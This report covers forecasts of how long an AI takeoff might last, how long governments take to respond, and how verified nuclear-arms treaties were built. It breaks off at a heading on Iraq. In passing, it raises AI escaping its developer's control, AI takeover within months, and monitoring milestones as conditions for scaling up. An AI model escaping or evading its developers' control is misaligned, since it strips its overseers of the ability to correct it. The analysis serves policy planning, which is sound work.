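# What AI governance could achieve during a five-to-ten-year takeoff

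## What a five-to-ten-year takeoff is and how to time a government response

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at key work to far beyond it. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which an AI that can do AI research helps build a better AI, which can then do more of that research. Some researchers expect this loop to carry AI from human level to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within weeks or months. Others think that a shortage of chips or increasingly difficult research problems would stretch the process over a decade or more.

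The length of a takeoff matters because governments take time to act. A parliament needs months to pass a law, and an agency needs longer to find people who can enforce it. If takeoff lasts a month, only the rules and institutions that already exist can shape it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that a fast takeoff would likewise leave very little time to solve the problem of controlling AI if it had not been solved beforehand. If takeoff lasts eight years, governments can watch the early part and respond to what they see, provided they can act before it ends.

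Slower growth also gives people time to learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by scaling it up from learning by waiting for side effects to appear at its present scale. In their model, nobody can undo an increase in scale, and the firm in charge may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow scaling gives people time to build institutions and find technical remedies. They also allow for harms that become harder to remedy at larger scale, in which case a year early in a takeoff is more useful to a regulator than a year late in it. The case for a cap is theoretical, and it leaves open whether any government could enforce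 one.

A long takeoff is not safer in every respect. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well than a fast one, but notes that very capable AI would disrupt economies and societies long before it became superhuman. Governments would have more time to respond, but they would have to do so during that disruption.

### What "slow" and "fast" mean

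The best-known classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which timed the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As AI Impacts, a research group, sets them out, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind Bostrom's reasoning:

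rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If the AI does the research, effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort does, intelligence grows only linearly and there is no intelligence explosion. Bostrom expected effort to jump once AI reached human level, at first because money and attention would pour in, and later because the AI would supply most of the effort itself. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author doubts the argument. The most disputed step comes early, where extra money and attention for a project do not show that the project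 will soon supply most of its own inputs.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 based on world output instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. At 3% a year, a more familiar rate, output takes about 23 years to double. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely rapid by historical standards. It differs from a fast takeoff in that the change is continuous.

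The two approaches can classify the same events differently, because AI can improve rapidly inside laboratories before companies deploy it. Even with immediate deployment, economic output can be a poor measure of how long a takeoff lasts. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. If human output stays at one unit, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, and it takes the total from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced one eighty-first of a unit, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of a doubling. This growth therefore fails the test for a slow takeoff, even though AI would have taken more than six years to grow from a thousandth of human output to parity with it.

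Other sources define "slow" in other ways. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses it to mean years. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA uses it to mean months or years, which is Bostrom's moderate class. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI laboratories, takes 18 months as its baseline for takeoff at full speed and treats 36 months as "a slow case". Without a definition, "slow takeoff" could mean anything from a few months to a few centuries.

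Some of the confusion arises because many people say "slow" when they mean "smooth." *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because useful AI arrives earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses graphs to argue that if a smooth takeoff and a sudden one reach the same level on the same day, the smooth one was higher on every day before that. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the article discusses, avoids both terms and measures takeoff by the number of years between AI that can automate 20% of jobs and AI at a truly human level.

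A government also needs to know how much calendar time it has. Here, a five-to-ten-year takeoff means that five to ten years pass between AI that automates most AI research work and superintelligence. That is moderate in Bostrom's scheme but very slow by the standards of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The definition of superintelligence comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also includes an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. Coding is only part of AI research, so the Automated Coder does not necessarily mark the start of takeoff as defined here. That start is also imprecise, because nobody has settled how to measure "most" of a research job.

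### Length and starting date

Takeoff is the period between AI taking over AI research and superintelligence. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts, though people often conflate the two when they say that superintelligence is near or far. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers only timelines, meaning the start date. A takeoff that starts in 2028 and lasts ten years ends in 2038, while one that starts in 2035 and lasts a year ends in 2036. The later start gives governments seven more years to prepare, but the shorter takeoff leaves them only a year to react.

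Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, happens on a separate timescale. Sarma and colleagues describe a combination that some analysts find especially worrying: capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes, so outsiders see little until a company decides to deploy. They also describe the view that superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research and development, because returns to research diminish or because hardware and data limits slow progress. A five-to-ten-year takeoff falls between this view and the rapid one. How likely it is depends on the takeoff models in the next section.

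### The four dates of a response

Each case in the later sections has four dates, because the date of a law's vote or a treaty's signing doesn't show when companies or states began to behave differently. The trigger is the event or finding after which a government or group of states began to act. The decision is when they signed, adopted or enacted a text. Entry into force is when the rule becomes legally binding. Operation is when officials or companies apply it in practice, for example when inspectors visit, auditors file reports or an agency refuses a licence. The lead time is the time from trigger to operation.

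An invented example shows how far apart the dates can lie.

| Date | When | What happens | Months since trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | January 2030 | Criminals use an AI system to shut down a country's hospitals | 0 |
| Decision | January 2031 | Parliament passes a law that requires a licence for the most capable AI models | 12 |
| Entry into force | January 2032 | The licence requirement becomes binding | 24 |
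| Operation | January 2034 | The new agency refuses its first licence | 48 |

Parliament passed this law within a year of the attack, which was quick, and gave companies another year before it became binding. By then, the agency had only a director and a rented office. It spent two more years hiring people who could test AI models, writing a test procedure, answering companies' objections to the draft and defending itself in court. The lead time was therefore four years. If a five-year takeoff had begun on the day of the attack, the law would have started to work with one year left.

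The four dates are harder to pin down in real cases. A treaty may become binding only when enough states have ratified it, and a large law may apply in stages over several years. The trigger is the date most open to judgement, because scientists have often given warnings long before any government acted, and choosing an earlier trigger makes the lead time longer. A striking advance in AI is not a trigger in itself. AI systems have passed professional examinations, and tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years have become too easy for them, yet Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. A takeoff could therefore be well under way before the first of the four dates.

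### Windows and points of no return

An intervention window opens when a measure becomes politically possible and closes at the point of no return, after which the measure can no longer prevent the outcome it was meant to prevent. Suppose that the licensing law in the example was politically impossible before the attack on the hospitals, and that in January 2033 someone publishes a dangerous model which thousands of people copy to their own computers. The window is then three years long. Parliament decides with two years left, but the law needs four years to work, so it fails to stop the model's release. A duty to report accidents might remain useful long after that date, so the point of no return has to be worked out separately for each measure and each danger.

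Waiting for visible harm uses up the time available to prepare. Sarma and colleagues use job losses as an example. Better unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up, so a government that starts when mass layoffs appear will leave people unprotected during the worst of the change. Growth figures may be an even worse signal. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that with AI the point of no return would probably come well before world growth speeds up. The latest safe date to start an action is the point of no return minus the action's lead time. The later comparison of what fits into five to ten years relies on this calculation.

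In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) gave a general reason why such windows tend to be narrow. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and that by the time the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that it is hard to control. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes this "Collingridge dilemma" worse because developers revise their systems quickly, the systems' workings are opaque, and failures can cascade from one sector to another. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on some forty years of experience to answer the starkest versions of the dilemma. Regulators of pollution usually came late and then caught up, and nuclear power and civil aviation kept disasters rare through layers of redundant safeguards. But the article cautions that catching up late works only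 where nature can absorb the harm in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It also counts diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technologies, a description that fits AI, among the hardest to manage.

### How the cases were chosen

The cases that follow cover the main tools that governments have tried or might try on AI. They include treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and on the ozone layer, technical standards under the European Union's AI Act, audits of companies, and controls on compute, the chips and processing power that train and run AI systems. They also include rules made after disasters, which show what governments manage under pressure, and proposals for a verified slowdown of AI, which show what remains to be built. Some of these efforts were quick, others were slow, and some failed. Efforts that never went into operation have no lead time to average,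 so counting only the successes would make governments look faster than they are.

Even a mixed list may make the prospects for AI look better than they are. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, Dasdan (2026) compared AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and judged the conditions for AI less favourable on most of them. The comparison is qualitative and is more about whether rivals can cooperate than how long they take, but it is still a reason to treat the lead time of a successful weapons treaty as closer to a favourable outcome for AI than to a typical one. However, officials drafting, negotiating and inspecting during a takeoff would have help from capable AI, which the people who made the weapons treaties did not have.

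## What takeoff models say about a five-to-ten-year course

A takeoff model calculates the length of a takeoff from how far AI has to improve, how much AI speeds up the research that improves it, and how quickly that research gets harder. Nobody can measure all of these quantities, so every forecast depends partly on the modeller's judgement. In the main published forecasts, a five-to-ten-year takeoff is possible but less likely than a shorter one, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development.

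### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published the first detailed model of this kind in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The model's basic quantity is effective compute, the processing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer can double effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding an algorithm that needs half as many.

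Davidson first estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, using the human brain as a guide, and then estimated how much less would suffice for an AI that could do 20% of those tasks. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross the gap between the two. As AI crosses this gap, it takes over more of the work of improving software and designing chips, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take over still more. But each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, which slows this growth.

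Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap takes four years without AI's help, or three if AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year from the halfway point.

Davidson gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. If the 30% between three and ten years is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 17% falls between five and ten years. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it reaches human level, well short of superintelligence, so this figure only approximates the chance of a five-to-ten-year takeoff as defined here.

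The model is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's settings put human-level AI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would also shorten the takeoff, since AI would cross the same gap in less time.

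### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 follows AI research through three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. The modellers estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for them. They then adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives.

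The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the research without people. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

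Taste matters so much because experiment compute limits how fast research can go. An Automated Coder might write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still have to run on thousands of chips for a week. Once code takes so little time to write, experiments have to wait for chips, and writing code even faster achieves little. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can then speed up mainly by choosing better experiments.

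Whether this leads to an explosion or a fizzle depends on which of two effects is stronger. AI's taste improves as AI improves, which makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also become harder to find. The modellers compare these effects using a ratio, *b*, which is the time AI's boost to research takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. They calculate *b* for improvements in taste alone, with no extra chips. Progress explodes if *b* is below 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas doublings take longer and longer if *b* is above 1.

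Small changes in *b*, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, greatly change how long takeoff lasts. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that superintelligence is eight doublings away. The eight doublings take about 19 months if *b* is 0.7, four years if it is 1, and more than eight years if it is 1.2. In this example, takeoff lasts five to ten years only if each doubling takes between 6% and 25% longer than the one before.

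The project's previous model, from early 2025, had a *b* of about 0.7. In the median case of the December model, *b* is 1.2, which would fall inside the five-to-ten-year range of the example. But takeoffs in the model are faster than *b* alone implies, because developers keep adding chips and better coding still helps a little. The results also vary widely. The doublings speed up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model. At the other extreme, the explosion dies out and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers add more compute.

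Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, published both the model's output with his preferred settings and his own adjusted view. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

| Length of takeoff | Model output | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| Over three years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The last row covers takeoffs of three to five years, five to ten years and several decades, as well as worlds in which AI never becomes superintelligent. Only part of Lifland's 40% therefore applies to five-to-ten-year takeoffs. Some of those takeoffs would be shorter if measured from the point at which AI does most AI research, which probably comes after the Automated Coder.

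Lifland raised the probability of short takeoffs mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those processes are slower than software research, but Lifland thought they might make a substantial difference within a year. Developers with vast amounts of AI labour might also switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Lifland thought unknown errors in the model were probably a reason to expect slower takeoffs, but gave them less weight.

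Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, trusted the model less on how long takeoff would last than on when it would start. He thought that the argument over how to model a takeoff mattered more than the value of any one setting, and that 2026 was unlikely to bring much evidence either way.

### What changed in 2026

Forecasts of when takeoff would start changed first. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

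The project was also checking its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, still far less than five years. They expected slower growth in chips and staff to lengthen it further, before counting any help from AI.

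Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), revised the modelled length of takeoff in both directions. In the earlier model, a developer benefited from a better algorithm immediately. In reality, the developer must first use it to train a new AI system, and adding these training runs to the model made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, however, argued that automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". To account for this, Halstead capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen with equal probability. This cap alone halves the share of takeoffs that last longer than five years. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for steps in real research that the model omits. These limits apply to the time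 from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out laws, treaties and voluntary restraint, so they show how much time governments would have if nobody slowed development.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Even their most aggressive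 August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The update reports that all its authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
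|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's boost to research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

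The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on one company's data and on METR's reading of it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The last method also relies on the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. When the modellers also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

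The update is mainly about when AI takes over research, but it also affects how fast progress might be afterward. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They therefore think it quite possible that AI will go from automating research to matching top human experts in less than a year. If AI takes over research in 2027 and takeoff still lasts five to ten years, superintelligence arrives between 2032 and 2037.

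Other forecasters agree with the direction of the update, but with less confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff uses world output, is more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

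### Can software improve itself without more chips?

The shortest takeoffs depend on a feedback loop in software alone. Once a developer has trained a system with a better algorithm, it can immediately run that system throughout a data centre, whereas new chips need factories and power stations.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) models this loop from the point when AI can do all AI research, with compute held fixed. The key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI labour to bring the next one sooner, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Davidson and Houlden judged it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less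 than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Those results do not directly tell us how long a takeoff would last, because nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress lie between automated research and superintelligence. If the gap would take three years to close at the recent pace, a five-year takeoff requires progress to slow just as AI takes over the work. If it would take 30 years, even a fivefold speed-up leaves a six-year takeoff.

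The AI Futures Project objects to a different part of Davidson and Houlden's method, which relies mainly on past trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a given level of performance, and converts every improvement into extra workers. The AI Futures modellers prefer to measure research taste directly, since they expect taste to drive any explosion, and they count the chips a developer would add along the way. In November they also used a simpler model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if the software loop is strong enough to explode.

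Evidence from AI labs makes a software loop more plausible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the training compute had typically been too high. But Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

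Both statements can be true, because developers made their algorithmic discoveries while their supply of chips was growing. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. At about 10^15 training operations, switching to the transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. The gain rose to 28-fold at about 10^17 operations and, by extrapolation, to about 91-fold at the scale of the first transformers. If developers stopped adding chips, future discoveries of this kind would help much less. Extrapolating from past algorithmic progress would therefore overestimate what AI could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

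The most recent data show progress speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its pretrained models, before any further training, predict held-out text from the company's own codebase. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More chips and better algorithms would both lower the error, so these figures alone do not show that software can continue the acceleration without more chips.

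### Institutions and the pace of effects

The strongest disagreement with these forecasts is about what AI research consists of. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

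In August, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. If that ability carries over to open-ended research, the second stage of the AI Futures Model could be short. If it doesn't, AI could write nearly all of a lab's code for years while people still choose the experiments. METR's estimate makes such a long delay less plausible, because it suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's whole research process, not only the coding.

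Kapoor and colleagues' central claim is that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such delays as fixed, and want to find out how far reforms could make drug testing faster and more efficient.

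Their view is compatible with a takeoff of one year followed by decades of adjustment. In that case, a government would have decades to reform its hospitals and labour laws, but only a year to influence how developers build superintelligence. The slow spread of AI through the economy would not delay a danger that arises inside a laboratory, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control before any customer has used it.

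### What could stretch a takeoff to five or ten years

In these models, a shortage of compute is the most direct way to get a long takeoff. If experiments remain the bottleneck and *b* stays above 1, AI improves only about as fast as developers can add chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, quarterly sales would be nearly a hundred times as large. A long takeoff of this kind therefore requires investment, electricity or chip production to fall well behind the recent trend, and to stay behind even once AI is valuable enough to justify enormous spending.

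Slow physical industry would help keep chips scarce. A chip factory takes years to build, and better software can't speed up some of the steps, such as waiting for concrete to set. Halstead and Lifland nevertheless expect AI to speed up hardware research and production enough to make long takeoffs less likely. Factories may not hold AI progress back for long if AI can redesign production before chips run short. Otherwise, progress may have to wait for factories that people design and build at an ordinary speed. Slow industry would make little difference if better software alone could produce superintelligence on existing chips.

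Deliberate slowing is the only one of these causes that governments and companies can choose. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits, defined partly by how well a model predicts text before further training. Each developer would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but pointed out that measuring text prediction this way ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

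In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much this gap matters. Among models that anyone can download, those equally good at predicting text still improved at 52% of the overall pace (range 35–75%). If the leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on text prediction could at most halve the speed of progress.

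Halving the speed would stretch a three-year takeoff to nearly six years, but a one-year takeoff to less than two. If developers adopted the cap two years into a three-year takeoff, it would stretch only the remaining year, and the whole takeoff would still last less than four. Stronger measures, such as the international agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, could add more time, but governments would have to negotiate and implement them before most of the takeoff had passed.

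## Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties with inspections

An agreement to slow AI would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. The closest precedents are treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, under which inspectors visit power stations and factories that a government could also use to make weapons. In four of the five cases below, governments took more than eight years to get from the triggering event to a system in operation. The exception was a change to inspections that already existed.

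| Agreement | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953: Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962: first inspection | 8 to 9 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954: fallout from an American test | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963, without inspectors | 9½ years |
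| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961: Irish resolution at the United Nations | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 in Finland; 1977 in West Germany and Japan | 10 or 15 years |
| Additional Protocol (stronger nuclear inspections) | 1991: discovery of Iraq's hidden programme | May 1997 | December 1997 in Australia; 2004 in the European Union | Country by country from entry into force | 6 or 13 years |
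| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1984: UN experts confirm chemical attacks on Iran | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997: first inspections | 13 years |

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

International inspection became a serious proposal within months of the first atomic bombs. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share nuclear science once all nations could agree on enforceable safeguards against its military use. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites the explanation that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt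 to make American dominance permanent.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would take nuclear material from the superpowers' stocks, distribute it for peaceful uses and make sure that nobody turned it into weapons. A conference at United Nations headquarters approved the *Statute* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 23 October 1956, and Hansard (1957) lists seventy countries that signed it three days later. The *Statute* came into force on 29 July 1957, and the IAEA held its first general conference in Vienna that October, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech.

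But the agency could not yet inspect anything. David Fischer, a South African diplomat, had helped draft its statute and ran its external relations from 1957. In *Looking back*, he recalled that the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard" that year and for several more. Countries that bought American nuclear technology accepted inspectors from the United States or from Euratom, the western European nuclear body, and some supplies moved without safeguards. Delegates on the agency's board spent much of 1958 arguing about which government should represent China.

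A later essay in *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) explains the delay. In January 1959 the board approved its first safeguards agreement, for one small Japanese reactor, over fierce opposition. Soviet delegates called safeguards a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. India and its supporters mistrusted foreign controls on a young industry, and several western European governments wanted to protect Euratom. The first general system of rules, adopted in 1961, required inspectors to give at least a week's notice, enter through a port or airport chosen by the host government, travel by prescribed routes and accept official escorts.

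The agency's first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway called NORA. It therefore took more than twice as long to reach an inspection as to found the agency. An AI agency could likewise exist for years before anyone let it inspect anything.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals, and the nuclear powers argued over a ban for the next eight years.

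Underground tests were the main obstacle. A country could detect an open-air test from far outside the other side's borders by its radioactive debris. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, and the seismometers of the time could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

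A chronology in TIME shows how small the gap between the two sides became. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961 and walked out of the three-power talks two months later, after 353 meetings. By February 1963 the United States would have settled for seven inspections and the Soviet Union might have accepted two or three, but neither side went further.

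On 15 July 1963, as new talks opened in Moscow, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even those two or three inspections. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported that he saw "no use arguing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. He and the British negotiator said that they still preferred a complete ban, but would accept one that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, without inspections. The three governments initialled a text on 25 July. They signed the treaty on 5 August and it entered into force on 10 October, according to SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023). It could operate from that day because no agency had to hire inspectors, and each side monitored the other with its own instruments.

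The treaty took longer than the ten days suggest. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, points out that they followed almost a decade of deliberation, and that the Western powers had long favoured a partial ban as the alternative to a complete one. The lead time also depends unusually heavily on the choice of trigger. It is one year instead of nine and a half if measured from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both sides into better relations.

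The treaty did not ban underground tests, and according to the National Security Archive, it made them routine and so helped the superpowers keep developing nuclear weapons. It reduced fallout, which had worried the public most, but did much less to slow the arms race.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for one in December 1961. Detailed negotiations began only in 1965. By then the Soviet Union had reversed its position on the IAEA, unexpectedly giving safeguards its full support in 1963. Fischer attributes this to better relations after the Cuban crisis, to the quarrel with China, which the Soviet Union had helped to build a bomb, and above all to fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. By 1968 the agency had rules for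 almost every kind of nuclear plant, so the treaty's negotiators could build on a system inspectors had already tried out.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The existing nuclear powers kept their weapons, accepted no compulsory inspections and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

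Countries accepted these terms partly because of the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined whether outsiders can tell the military use of each of 24 technologies from its civilian use, and how widely armies and industries rely on it. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an outsider needs to see inside. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector inside the plant learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

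The IAEA's board approved the new safeguards system in 1971. It works like a financial audit of uranium and plutonium. A government reports how much material each plant holds and how much has come in or gone out. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, take measurements, put seals on containers and send samples to a laboratory. They look for missing quantities large enough to matter, about eight kilograms for plutonium.

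West Germany and Japan did not want inspections to expose their factories to foreign competitors, and the treaty would have had little value without the two countries. The board therefore kept inspections to a minimum. Inspectors could normally visit only agreed "strategic points" in plants that the government had declared.

The treaty gave countries 18 months to complete their safeguards agreements. Finland's came into force in February 1972. Euratom's non-nuclear members, including West Germany, ratified the treaty only in 1975, after arranging for the IAEA and Euratom to inspect together. Japan ratified it in 1976, and their agreements all came into force in 1977. The lead time was therefore 15 years for the countries whose plants had caused most of the concern.

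It might have taken even longer without outside pressure. The treaty banned its members from supplying nuclear fuel to countries without nuclear weapons that were outside the safeguards, so the United States could not legally keep fuelling West German, Belgian and Italian reactors until those countries joined. Governments that wanted electricity therefore had a practical reason to complete the process. An AI agreement would need a comparable incentive, and access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate.

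### Iraq and the stronger inspections of 1997

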